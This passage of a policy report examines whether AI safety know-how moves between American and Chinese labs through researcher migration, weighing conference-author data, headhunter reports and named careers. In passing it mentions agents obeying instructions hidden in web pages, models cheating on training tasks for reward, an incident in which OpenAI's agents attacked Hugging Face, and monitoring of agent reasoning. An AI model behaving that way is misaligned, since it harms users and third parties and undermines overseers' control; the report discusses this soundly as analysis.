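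Colleagues who had never worked with a returnee or a foreign co-author seemed to benefit as well. At a typical institution, one additional returnee was associated with scores about 17% higher among these scientists. Oddly, this is more than the gain from writing a paper with a returnee. Perhaps these scientists started from lower scores, so a similar improvement was a larger percentage. The university may also have been improving for other reasons, such as a new laboratory that attracted the returnee. The analysis adjusted for how strong each institution already was, but not for improvements that were about to happen. Across all local scientists, the relationship was weaker.

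The money that comes with a recruit is another complication. The slides of *Bootstrapping Science* (2024), which concern a government programme for young scientists, list a bonus of $75,000 for each recruit and possible research funds of $154,000 to $460,000. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received something with the change over the same period in a group that did not. This removes any fixed gap between good and bad departments, but it can't by itself separate the effect of what a recruit knows from the effect of the equipment that the recruit's grant pays for.

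Ru and co-authors also found that the gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and weak or absent in the life sciences. They suspect that some fields are better able to use what returnees know (a difference in absorptive capacity), but they did not test this. If the effect varies this much between neighbouring sciences, the 15% figure is no guide to its size in AI safety.

Studies of the returnees' own work disagree. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reported that scientists recruited by one government programme published more than similar scientists who stayed overseas. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) cites a review in which scientists in such a programme published about 30% less after returning than before. These findings could both be right, because the first compares returnees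 with other scientists and the second compares them with their own earlier record. Publication counts may not matter much to a company anyway, since a researcher who stops publishing could spend the time teaching colleagues.

Where someone earned a degree may be a poor guide to what they bring back. Tian (2016), in *Brain circulation, diaspora and scientific progress*, found that returnees with Chinese degrees, not those with foreign ones, drove the growth in China's research output. Those with Chinese degrees had presumably gone abroad later to work or visit. If AI is similar, a count of Chinese researchers with American doctorates would miss many of the people who matter.

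### When the know-how is about safety

The chipmakers wanted to make better chips, and the chemists wanted to publish in better journals. Patents and citations record this kind of knowledge, which the new employer was already eager to use. Safety practices usually add costs before they bring any benefit. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack raises its computing costs. A newcomer who proposed similar monitoring elsewhere would have to persuade the new employer to pay for it.

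Song and colleagues found that newly hired engineers taught a firm more when they worked outside its main fields, but a chipmaker that hires an expert in an unfamiliar kind of chip normally intends to start making it. Safety, however, may be outside an AI company's main work because the company has not yet built up a team, which gives a newcomer unusual freedom, or because nobody there cares about it, in which case the newcomer will probably achieve nothing.

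Some safety know-how is commercially valuable. Businesses don't want an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page, and developers don't want a model that cheats on its training tasks and ends up worse at real ones. Methods for preventing these failures should spread through hiring, much as chip designs did. Demand is likely to be weaker for tests of rare, severe harms, which few customers would notice.

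A bad copy of a dangerous-capability test is also harder to notice than a bad copy of a TEA laser. The laser either worked or did not, so a laboratory knew when its copy had failed and went back for another visit. A company that copies the test badly gets a low score, which looks like evidence that its model lacks the dangerous capability, so the company has no obvious reason to ask for help.

Whether one person can carry a practice to another organisation depends on whether the knowledge belongs to that person or to a group. In his later work Collins argued that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to groups, as Taber (2013) explains in a review. He included the kind of craft skill that fails to pass between laboratories until they exchange staff. Handling an alert about a misbehaving agent is a plausible example from AI. One person has to recognise that the alert is serious, and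 another has to know how to stop the run without losing a week's work. Their manager needs to have treated the last false alarm as reasonable caution. Someone who has done one of these jobs for years may never have thought about the others.

A single visitor was nevertheless enough in Glasgow, because the team already had apparatus, plenty of experience and a strong wish to succeed, and he needed to supply only what was missing. A safety specialist who joined a company with a working red team could be just as effective. At a company without one, the specialist would first have to recruit and teach a team, and a senior management position might help more with that than technical skill.

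### Contact without a change of job

The Moscow physicist never left his job in Moscow. Most of the TEA transfers didn't require a long stay either, though they usually required some earlier acquaintance. Two North American laboratories got in touch because a member of one had been best man at the wedding of a member of the other.

Hannas and colleagues argue that China gains a great deal from scientists who remain abroad. Their main example is Gao Huajian, a materials mechanics specialist who spent some forty years overseas before moving to Tsinghua University in 2024. According to an official biography, he had in recent years worked in China for more than two months a year. He also trained 35 doctoral students and 37 postdoctoral researchers, more than 20 of whom returned to prominent posts in China. Counting his move as a single transfer in 2024 would miss nearly all of this. One career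 says little about how common the pattern is, but Xie and Freeman (2020), in *The Contribution of Chinese Diaspora Researchers to Global Science*, found a similar link across many papers. Papers from China were more likely to cite foreign work if one of that work's authors belonged to the Chinese diaspora.

Knowledge can also flow back to the old employer. According to *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. Presumably former colleagues stayed in touch, or the old employer began paying attention to where its people had gone. An American AI company that loses a researcher to a Chinese firm could learn about Chinese safety work in the same way.

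It is uncertain how much of this happens between rival AI companies. Competition made even the university physicists guarded. Most told Collins that anyone could come and look around, but some answered only the questions a visitor thought to ask. One said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The laboratory that helped most freely was a government one, so far ahead of the British universities that it had little to lose. OpenAI and Tencent have far more to lose than those universities did, and their staff can't show visitors a training run the way the physicists could show them a laboratory.

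Continuing contact would be especially valuable in AI because knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hannas and colleagues note that what a returnee knows becomes less relevant with time. Yao left OpenAI in 2025, before the company built new tests in 2026 in response to failures of its long-running model. He could have taken the habit of turning failures into tests, but not those tests.

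## How many AI researchers move between the United States and China

Nobody has published a count of the people who move between American and Chinese frontier laboratories. Most of the available figures describe people who wrote papers for a single academic conference. According to some figures, Chinese researchers are going home in growing numbers, while according to others, most are staying in America. Both are roughly right, because the counts start from different groups of people.

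### Where conference authors work

In 2020 the think tank MacroPolo began using researchers who publish at NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, as a stand-in for the world's best AI researchers. NeurIPS is the largest and most prestigious AI conference, and it accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo's staff drew random samples of papers, with 675 authors for 2019 and 867 for 2022, and looked up each author on LinkedIn and personal websites. They recorded where each person had earned a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work.

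MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, revived the project with the Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* in September 2026. They traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, using the career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, AI coding tools helped process the data and people checked the results.

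Among the traced authors, 40.6% worked in China and 34.2% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. MacroPolo's smaller sample put the American share for 2022 at 42%. A gap of a few points between studies therefore means little, but a change this large is hard to attribute to sampling.

The conference grew sharply from 9,617 authors in 2022, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. If the traced authors are representative, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,400 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. America's share fell because China added new authors faster, which can happen without any researchers leaving America for China.

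### How returnees disappear from the flow figures

Carnegie China treats researchers as Chinese in origin if they took their first degree in China. The 2025 sample included 5,903 of them. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that 68.7% of these researchers worked in China, up from 56.6% in 2022, and 21.2% worked in the United States, down from 31.8%.

The first of those figures is called the retention rate, but the name is misleading because the rate compares only where researchers took their first degree with where they work now. Someone who took a first degree at Tsinghua, a doctorate at Stanford and then a job in Beijing counts as retained, just like a classmate who never left Beijing.

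The study's flow figures have the same gap. They show an outflow of 1,847 researchers from China and an inflow of 118, a net loss of 1,729 "in 2025", although the moves were not all made that year. The outflow counts everyone in the sample who took a first degree in China and now works elsewhere, including anyone who left thirty years ago. The inflow counts people with first degrees from other countries who now work in China. Researchers who took a first degree in China, went abroad and returned are in neither group.

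The most quoted result is that America has 30 researchers of Chinese origin for each researcher of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022. The summary of *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, describes the one researcher in China as having "made the opposite journey". That phrase could also describe Chinese researchers who return home from America, but the ratio counts researchers in China only if they took their first degree in America.

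The ratio also depends on very few people. About 1,250 researchers in the 2025 sample had Chinese first degrees and American jobs, so a ratio of 30 to one implies that about 42 people working in China count as American by this definition. The same calculation for 2022 gives ten. Two more people would have lowered that year's ratio from 46 to about 39, and two fewer would have raised it to about 58, so the drop to 30 may not reflect much real change. Some of the 42 may also be Chinese citizens who took their first degrees in the United States and later went home, whom most people would call returnees.

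### How many of those who studied abroad come back

The Economist tried to count returnees directly in March 2026, following MacroPolo's method with a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers by nearly 4,000 authors. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 28% had returned to China, up from 12% in 2019, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish republication of the analysis.

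A returnee here is someone who earned a graduate degree in any foreign country and now works in China, whether or not they ever worked abroad.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many returnees Carnegie China's retention rate includes. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which drew on the same analysis, reported that about three-fifths of researchers with Chinese first degrees had continued their studies in China. If the other two-fifths went abroad and 28% of them came back, returnees make up about 11% of the whole group. In Carnegie China's sample, that would be about 660 people, more than five times the 118 that Carnegie China counts as moving to China. The estimate could easily be off by a hundred or more, since the two samples differ and some of the two-fifths may not have gone to graduate school.

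Part of the rise from 12% to 28% could come from changes in who publishes. If Chinese researchers at American companies now write fewer papers, they would drop out of the sample, and the share in China would rise even if nobody else had gone home. There is some evidence of this. In 2022, three companies were among the ten institutions with the most NeurIPS authors, and in 2025 only Google was, although universities may have grown faster. But to explain the entire rise, nearly two-thirds of the researchers abroad would have had to stop publishing at the conference. That seems far too many, so the return rate itself has probably risen.

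### The same hundred people, six years later

Following named individuals avoids losing track of people who stop publishing. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) went back to MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors, 100 of whom had undergraduate degrees from China and were at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

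Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked at companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Many had moved from universities into companies during the six years, so they may not have acquired the kind of know-how found in frontier laboratories until after the study began. This makes them more relevant as possible future carriers than they were in 2019.

Of the ten who left for China, two founded companies, one of them Moonshot, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors. So at most five of the original hundred went into Chinese companies, and those companies may not all train frontier models.

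Because the sample is small, the true share leaving for China could plausibly have been anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The study also compares only two dates, so it can't show whether departures sped up towards the end. Six years may be too short a follow-up. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an early version of an independent site that also uses OpenReview histories, puts the typical return at seven to ten years after the doctorate. If that is right, some of the 87 have not yet reached the stage when researchers tend to return. The Atlas gives little detail of its method, so its estimate is more a reason to repeat the follow-up in a few years than to doubt the study's result now.

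### What the headhunters reported

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported a figure that more closely reflects movement between companies. Three recruitment firms in China and San Francisco that specialise in AI told the newspaper they had helped more than 30 researchers return from the United States in the previous twelve months, up from single digits the year before. VietNamNet's *Lý do các nhà khoa học AI hàng đầu ồ ạt rời* relayed the report in Vietnamese.

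These recruiting firms benefit when people believe that many researchers are returning to China. A researcher who hears that dozens of colleagues have already gone home may be more willing to take a recruiter's call, and a Chinese company that hears it may decide to hire a recruiter. Mint reported that Allen Sun, a Beijing headhunter, booked a trip to California as soon as Meta announced in April that it would lay off 10% of its staff. Some of his clients let him promise pay that matches or exceeds Silicon Valley salaries. Sun's account may be accurate, but he deals with researchers who are thinking of leaving, so it doesn't show how common leaving is among researchers overall.

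A rise in placements could also mean the three firms won more business. Nobody outside the firms can check the numbers, and "single digits" could mean two or nine.

But the figure leaves out everyone who moved without these headhunting firms' help. Chinese companies also recruit directly. KrASIA reported that Ant Group, Taobao and the video company Kuaishou all had booths at NeurIPS to look for returnees. When the Greek site Infocom retold the story, it wrote that more than thirty top researchers had relocated to China, which reads as a total rather than a count of the headhunters' placements.

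Three busy recruitment firms could plausibly have placed 30 people even if departures had not accelerated. Ten departures per hundred researchers over six years is a little under 2% a year. Scaling up Carnegie China's sample gives roughly 3,100 NeurIPS authors in the United States with first degrees from China. At that earlier rate, about 50 of them would leave for China each year, to join either universities or companies. If departures have accelerated, the total could be much higher.

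### Fitting the figures together

Of 100 hypothetical researchers with Chinese first degrees, about 60 would stay in China for graduate school and 40 would go abroad, of whom 11 would later return. Carnegie China would count the roughly 70 working in China as retained. The Economist would look only at the 40 who went abroad and report that 28% had returned. Sheehan and Zhuang would start with the 20 or so who had settled in the United States and find that two left for China within six years. The headhunters would know only about those their clients had recruited.

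| Source | Whom it starts with | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie China | 5,903 authors of 2025 papers with Chinese first degrees | 69% work in China, 21% in the US | Whether those in China ever left |
| The Economist, in La Nación | Chinese authors of 2025 papers with foreign graduate degrees | 28% had returned (12% in 2019) | Whether they had worked abroad |
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 people with Chinese first degrees at US institutions in 2019 | 87 still at US institutions in 2025, ten at Chinese ones | Moves by those who arrived after 2019 |
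| Financial Times, in VietNamNet | Researchers placed by three recruitment firms | More than 30 returns from the US in a year | Moves made without those firms |

Broader statistics on Chinese students seem to conflict in the same way. Mint reports that about 6,700 Chinese nationals earned American research doctorates in the year to June 2024, and four in five said they intended to stay. It also cites a 2025 LinkedIn survey in which 59% of Chinese doctoral students overseas planned to go home, up from 38% a year earlier. The LinkedIn survey was conducted later and included students in other countries, where staying may be harder. Neither figure is limited to AI. China's Education Ministry also counted 535,600 students returning in 2025, but that total covers all fields and includes people with one-year master's degrees.

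### People who do not write conference papers

NeurIPS authors usually have a new technical idea and permission to publish it. The engineer who sets a misuse classifier's threshold may have neither, and the same is true of the manager who decides that a test result is bad enough to delay a release. The conference figures therefore would not change if either of them moved to China.

Hindustan Times noted that Carnegie China's sample over-represents universities, under-represents industry, and depends on authors keeping their profiles up to date. Ma and Yang say this doesn't affect the direction of the results for the United States and China. That may well be true of where researchers work in general, but it is little help in estimating how many people have left a safety team.

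The Economist also looked at 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5. Only 15% had a degree of any kind from a Chinese institution, whereas about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a Chinese first degree. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's list includes people in marketing and design, but laboratories also differ from one another. When Meta assembled its "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, a leaked list indicated that half its researchers came from China. A national average taken from conference papers would have been too high for OpenAI and too low for Meta's laboratory.

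A better count would take the people named in laboratories' system cards and technical reports and follow them for years, as Sheehan and Zhuang did with a hundred researchers. It would miss staff whom a company chose not to credit, but it could distinguish someone who went home after a doctorate from someone who went home after three years at OpenAI.

### Returning, never leaving, and moving to American firms

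Researchers who return home create the most obvious contact between the two research communities. They know people on both sides, and can call a former colleague to ask why a method isn't working. The Business Times' *归国者*, a Chinese-language article about returnees, reported that they are still few in number but often hold senior posts. It also reported that more AI scientists have returned to universities than to companies, which makes contact easier because universities have less to lose by talking than rival companies do.

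Many more researchers never leave China. The share who remain there after a first degree in the country rose from 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025, according to figures from The Economist cited in VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*. The 2019 figure is uncertain, since Sheehan and Zhuang put 37% of the same group at Chinese institutions that year, but the rise is steep from either starting point. One possible reason for the difference is that MacroPolo recorded both where people worked and where their employer had its headquarters, so someone in Tencent's American office could count as being in either country.

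A Tsinghua official told the Financial Times that about 20% of the university's engineering graduates now apply for doctorates in the United States, down from 50% before the pandemic. Visa rules and better jobs in China are two causes. DeepSeek, whose staff mostly trained in China, has hired some of these graduates.

Researchers who stay in China can read American papers and meet their authors at conferences, but they have no former American colleagues. The effect on the number of people returning will take longer to appear. If the Atlas is right about timing, people returning in 2026 mostly finished their doctorates between 2016 and 2019 and left China several years before that. If students decide against American doctorates now, fewer people will be able to return in the late 2030s.

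However, the pool of possible returnees hasn't begun to shrink. The share of Chinese-trained authors who work in the United States fell from 32% to 21% in three years, but their estimated number rose from about 1,400 to 3,100 because the conference grew. Returns could therefore keep rising for some years, even as a growing majority of Chinese researchers have never lived abroad. Foreigners working in China are unlikely to make up for this lack of contact, since Hindustan Times calculated that 97% of the authors working there took their first degree in China.

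Movement from Chinese companies to American ones is the least measured. VietNamNet, relaying the Financial Times report, says Meta had recently recruited AI engineers from Alibaba, but not how many. Any who had published at NeurIPS would presumably be among the 1,847 in Carnegie China's outflow, but that figure would also include NeurIPS authors who left China to start a doctorate and have never worked for a Chinese firm.

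The Atlas finds that 79% of researchers who earned their doctorates in China are in China now, so about a fifth went abroad after training there. Its summary figures don't show where they went or how many had worked in industry before leaving.

People who make this move can also carry know-how, and they can stay in contact with the company they left, as the patent evidence from semiconductor firms suggested. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models and cannot recall them afterward. An engineer who had worked on those models might know what the company checks before release, which Meta would have trouble learning from the published model alone.

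## Whether the researchers who move have worked on safety

Counts of movers don't record what anyone worked on before leaving. Individual careers do, but only a handful are well documented, mostly those of people who took senior posts. Three tests help to show whether such a person could be a carrier:

1. The person worked at a frontier laboratory.
2. They left recently enough for current safety practice to exist there.
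3. Their own work was close to safety.

Early 2025 is a reasonable date to use for the second test, because by then OpenAI was rating each model's risk before release and had put a monitor on its agent Operator.

| Researcher | Move | Frontier laboratory? | Recent enough? | Close to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Carnegie Mellon to China, 2019; later founded Moonshot | Only as an intern | No | No sign of it |
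| Roger Jiang | Left OpenAI in 2023; later founded a robotics start-up | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wu Yonghui | Google to ByteDance, 2025 | Yes | Just | No sign of it |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI to Tencent, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind to Alibaba, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably in part |
| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI to Tencent, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |

Nobody in the table clearly passes all three.

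### Two who left early

Yang Zhilin runs Moonshot, so his knowledge of safety would matter a great deal if it were current. He interned at Google and Meta, finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019 and went straight back to China, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). That was three years before ChatGPT, when there were no popular chatbots whose refusals needed tuning and no agents to monitor. He could have brought back research skill and useful friendships, but Moonshot must have got nearly all of its present safety practice some other way.

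Of the six, Roger Jiang comes closest to being a safety specialist. Shen reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer launches robotics start-up, joining race to produce intelligent machines* that he left OpenAI in June 2023, having worked on RLHF (training on human preferences) for GPT-4 and on checking its data for contamination. The paper that introduced InstructGPT, the model in which OpenAI first applied RLHF to a wide range of instructions, lists an "Xu Jiang" among its nine primary authors. This is probably the same man, since the surname, employer and speciality match. The paper describes the work as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, whose purpose was to make models do what people intend.

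InstructGPT shows how hard it can be to separate safety know-how from capability know-how. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team gave contractors a screening test and hired 40 of them to write and rank answers. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. On tasks where it should have used only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was also far more useful, which any company would want, whatever it thought of safety. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

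Someone who had worked on this would know details the paper can only summarise, such as which contractors to reject and what to do when two good ones disagree. But the basic method was public by 2022, and the Fudan team had worked out much of the rest by 2023. Jiang also left OpenAI 19 months before it released Operator, so he could not have learned there how to monitor such an agent in public use.

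Jiang's start-up, Light Robotics, plans to make companion robots for consumers and does not train frontier models. It has offices in Shenzhen and Singapore. Safety know-how could be useful there, because people may become attached to a companion robot in unhealthy ways. OpenAI has studied how its models should respond to signs of emotional dependency, but it seems to have done most of that research after Jiang left.

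### Four who took senior posts

Wu Yonghui spent 17 years at Google and was one of the main researchers in charge of its Gemini models, according to Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*. He became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind in September 2023 and reportedly joined ByteDance on 17 February 2025, as Yicai Global's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* noted. ByteDance put him in charge of basic research in Seed, its model-building department, reporting directly to the chief executive.

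Wu Yonghui's published reputation has nothing to do with safety. LabIndex's *Wu Yonghui (吴永辉)* highlights a 2016 paper on machine translation and early work on Gemini, though the website is anonymous and worth treating with some caution. As a vice-president responsible for Gemini, he presumably heard people argue about whether a model was ready for release. He may have made some of those decisions himself, which would be valuable experience, but the accounts of his move don't mention it.

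LabIndex also places him in San Jose, California, managing about 1,500 people, but NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push* reported that he left California for ByteDance. If LabIndex is right, he changed employers without emigrating, and a study that counts people by country would miss his move. He could still tell ByteDance's engineers what he knew, but much of that would happen over video calls, which would make it harder to show them anything.

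Zhou Hao's new job is the closest to safety work. He led reinforcement learning for Gemini before joining Alibaba in January 2026, according to The Business Times. KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen* reported in March that he would lead post-training research for the Qwen models. Post-training includes training a model to refuse certain requests, so if Zhou knows how Google did that, he is well placed to use that knowledge at Alibaba.

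But Gemini's refusals may have been somebody else's job. Reinforcement learning on a large model also covers mathematics, programming, tool use and much else, and a company that hires Zhou, who led that work, probably wants his help with those first. He is more likely to know how to keep models from earning reward through unintended shortcuts. Anyone in his position would have seen models do this, and would have had to decide what information to give the graders. I therefore expect Zhou to know more that a safety team could use than Wu does, even though Wu held the higher rank.

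Yao Shunyu may have learned about safety from a product he helped to build. VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* reports that he joined OpenAI in August 2024 and led the development of its Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator. OpenAI gave Operator several layers of protection, including refusing high-risk tasks and asking the user to confirm before critical actions. It kept the same approach in May 2025, when it replaced the underlying model with a more capable one, according to an addendum to the system card (OpenAI, 2025). Yao was still at OpenAI then, so he could have seen which safeguards carried over easily to the new model and which needed rebuilding.

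Yao's doctoral work at Princeton is also indirectly connected to safety. ReAct, one of his best-known methods, has a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Yao was trying to make agents work better, but someone who understands how an agent's reasoning affects its actions should quickly see why a team would want to monitor that reasoning.

He doesn't describe himself as a safety researcher. At his first public appearance after joining Tencent, he said he had been "busy building models and products" (Yu, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*). NDTV reported that his personal goal was to establish a long-term organisation in China for developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across intellectual tasks. Tencent didn't hire him to work on safety, though his later remarks in Hong Kong suggest he may care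 about it too.

Tian Yonglong left OpenAI most recently. He worked on visual perception at Google until May 2024 and joined OpenAI that October, where he helped develop models that generate images and other media, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reported that by September 2026 he was head of multimodal models for Tencent's Hunyuan team. Image generators need safeguards against uses such as faking photographs of real people, but neither article connects him with that work.

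Even Tian missed some of what OpenAI has learned. Tencent confirmed that he had joined by 8 July 2026, according to 郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*. A few days later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company extended its monitoring in response. A laboratory can learn a lot from one such incident, and researchers who left shortly before it have to rely on public accounts.

### Safety specialists who changed jobs

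A news search found no one who left an American laboratory's safety team for a Chinese developer. The closest case is Jiang, who founded a robotics company after leaving.

Such moves may still have happened without being reported, since journalists tend to write about vice-presidents and chief scientists. If a red-teamer with four years' experience took a job at Alibaba, the only public sign might be an updated LinkedIn profile. Chinese recruiters also approach people at companies with large safety teams. Mint reports that Allen Sun, the Beijing headhunter, looks for Chinese-born staff at companies including Anthropic and Google. Some safety researchers may well have had offers.

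Most of the safety specialists whose moves made the news went to other American organisations. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team and led its work on users who show signs of emotional dependency, then joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her manager there, Jan Leike, left OpenAI in 2024. Leike helped lead the InstructGPT project, and two of his co-authors on that paper had left OpenAI by the time it came out, one for Anthropic and the other for the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit. Chinese-born specialists can also move to other American organisations. Lilian Weng, who led OpenAI's safety systems work, left in 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines Lab in San Francisco.

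A safety specialist who is unhappy at one laboratory can find similar work nearby, often with people they already know. A Chinese company would have to offer something better to recruit them, and it may not be trying to do so.

Some safety researchers in China trained abroad. Yang Yaodong earned his doctorate at University College London and leads alignment research at Peking University. Lu Chaochao studied at Cambridge and works on safe and trustworthy AI at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. Neither seems to have come from a frontier laboratory's safety team. In London, Yang mainly studied interactions among many learning agents, and his best-known alignment work came after he returned. Lu's earlier work was largely on causality. Both probably acquired most of their safety know-how after returning to China.

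Researchers who want to specialise in safety may be more likely to move to universities and institutes than to companies. The Business Times reported that Chinese institutions of this kind have recruited at least dozens of AI scholars with overseas backgrounds since 2020. A professor can publish on safety and train students who later join companies. Know-how would reach companies more slowly this way, and the professor would pass on research skills more than procedures for releasing models.

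### A rough estimate of the number of carriers

Suppose 30 researchers return from the United States each year, half of them come from frontier laboratories, and 5% of that half worked on safety teams. That gives 30 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.75 researchers with safety-team experience a year, or about three every four years.

Only the first of these numbers has a source. It comes from the recruitment firms' count of more than 30 returns in twelve months, and that count is loose. InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026), which relayed the count in April 2026, included Wu among the thirty, although he had reportedly joined ByteDance fourteen months earlier. The other two numbers are guesses, so it makes sense to vary them.

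| Assumptions | Returns a year | From frontier laboratories | Of those, from safety teams | Carriers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting illustration | 30 | 50% | 5% | 0.75 |
| The year before, taking "single digits" as five | 5 | 50% | 5% | 0.13 |
| Safety staff rarely go | 30 | 50% | 1% | 0.15 |
| Recruitment firms place only a third of returnees | 90 | 50% | 5% | 2.25 |
| Everything high | 90 | 75% | 10% | 6.75 |

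The results range from about one researcher with safety experience moving every eight years to nearly seven a year. One every eight years would hardly matter, but seven a year could make a real difference because there are only about half a dozen leading Chinese developers.

The true number of returns could easily be well above 30, because companies also hire people directly, without a headhunter, for example by recruiting their leaders' former colleagues. Tian had worked with Yao at OpenAI before joining him at Tencent. Qiao Siyuan, a Google DeepMind researcher, joined ByteDance shortly after Wu did, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). But people tend to know colleagues in their own field, so a capability researcher's network would probably bring in more capability researchers. Direct hiring could therefore triple the number of returns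 while increasing the number of people who carry safety know-how by less.

I trust the 5% assumption least. Even if one in twenty people at a laboratory worked on safety, their share among those leaving for China would depend on who Chinese companies want to hire. The documented hires were for basic research, agents, post-training and vision. The estimate also assumes that everyone from a safety team carries safety know-how to another laboratory, although some would go to universities or, like Jiang, to a start-up in another field.

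Some of those who arrive will leave again. Qiao had moved to Meta by November 2025, less than a year after joining ByteDance. TMTPost mentions another researcher, Jiang Lu, who left Google for ByteDance in February 2024 and then went to Apple. The Glasgow physicists needed only two short visits from their Moscow colleague, so a few months may be long enough to teach one skill, but is probably too short to build a safety team.

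The absence of a known case is weak evidence about which row is right. If carriers arrive at random at an average rate of 0.75 a year, the chance of a year with none is about 47% (e<sup>−0.75</sup>). At 6.75 a year it would be about 0.1%, so the highest row would look untenable if every move made the news. But if the press reported only one in five, we would expect 1.35 reported cases a year, and the chance of seeing none would be about 26%. A careful search of LinkedIn for former safety staff would be a much better check than reading more newspapers.

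### What capability researchers learn about safety

Counting only people from safety teams may miss most of the people who carry safety know-how, because a laboratory's safety practices affect many people who don't work on safety. The engineer who trains a model has to produce versions for the testers to attack, fix the problems they find, and wait while others decide about the release. After two or three releases, that engineer knows roughly which steps happen in what order, how long they take, and which problems caused delays.

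Product teams also make some safety decisions themselves. On a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, three members of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent team described how they had built the agent, and they discussed safeguards for real-world actions as well as reinforcement learning. This is to be expected, because the people who train an agent to buy things have to decide when it should stop and ask the user.

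The argument is strongest for what might be called training hygiene, the habits that stop a training run from spoiling a model's behaviour or hiding its faults. For example, OpenAI found that it had accidentally given graders access to a model's reasoning. The people who write graders and the code around them are probably mostly capability researchers, and some of them would have had to change how they worked after that discovery. A reinforcement-learning engineer could take their new habits to another employer without ever having thought of them as safety work.

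If one in five of the researchers returning from frontier laboratories had picked up safety know-how of this kind, which is another guess, the starting illustration would give three carriers a year instead of 0.75. Two of the six people in the table, Yao and Jiang, have a documented connection with safety work, and Zhou probably has one. But those six are known because they were senior or unusual, so we can't use them to estimate the share among ordinary engineers.

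I find the argument convincing for routines and less so for skills. British physicists failed when they tried to learn how to build a TEA laser from people who had all the details but had never built one. A capability researcher who has waited for the results of a dangerous-capability test is in much the same position as the people those physicists consulted. They could tell Tencent or Alibaba to run such a test before a release, which anyone can learn from a system card, but they probably couldn't say whether to believe a low score.

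A large safety team may even leave capability researchers knowing less about safety. If specialists run the red-teaming and watch the alerts, the people who build the models can leave safety to them. At a smaller laboratory with few specialists, the builders would have to do more of the safety work themselves. A capability researcher from such a laboratory might know more about safety than one from OpenAI or Google, even if the laboratory as a whole knew less.

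## Visa rules, secrecy and exit controls

Researchers learn how a frontier laboratory tests its models mainly by working there. Many Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories first came to the United States as students, so American visa rules reduce the number of people who might carry this knowledge years later. Trade-secret law and company secrecy limit what people may take when they change jobs. Chinese exit controls apply when someone tries to leave China, even for a week.

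### Entering the United States

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making civilian research serve the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation has no end date, and Infocom's report on the Carnegie China study described visa limits of this kind as still in place.

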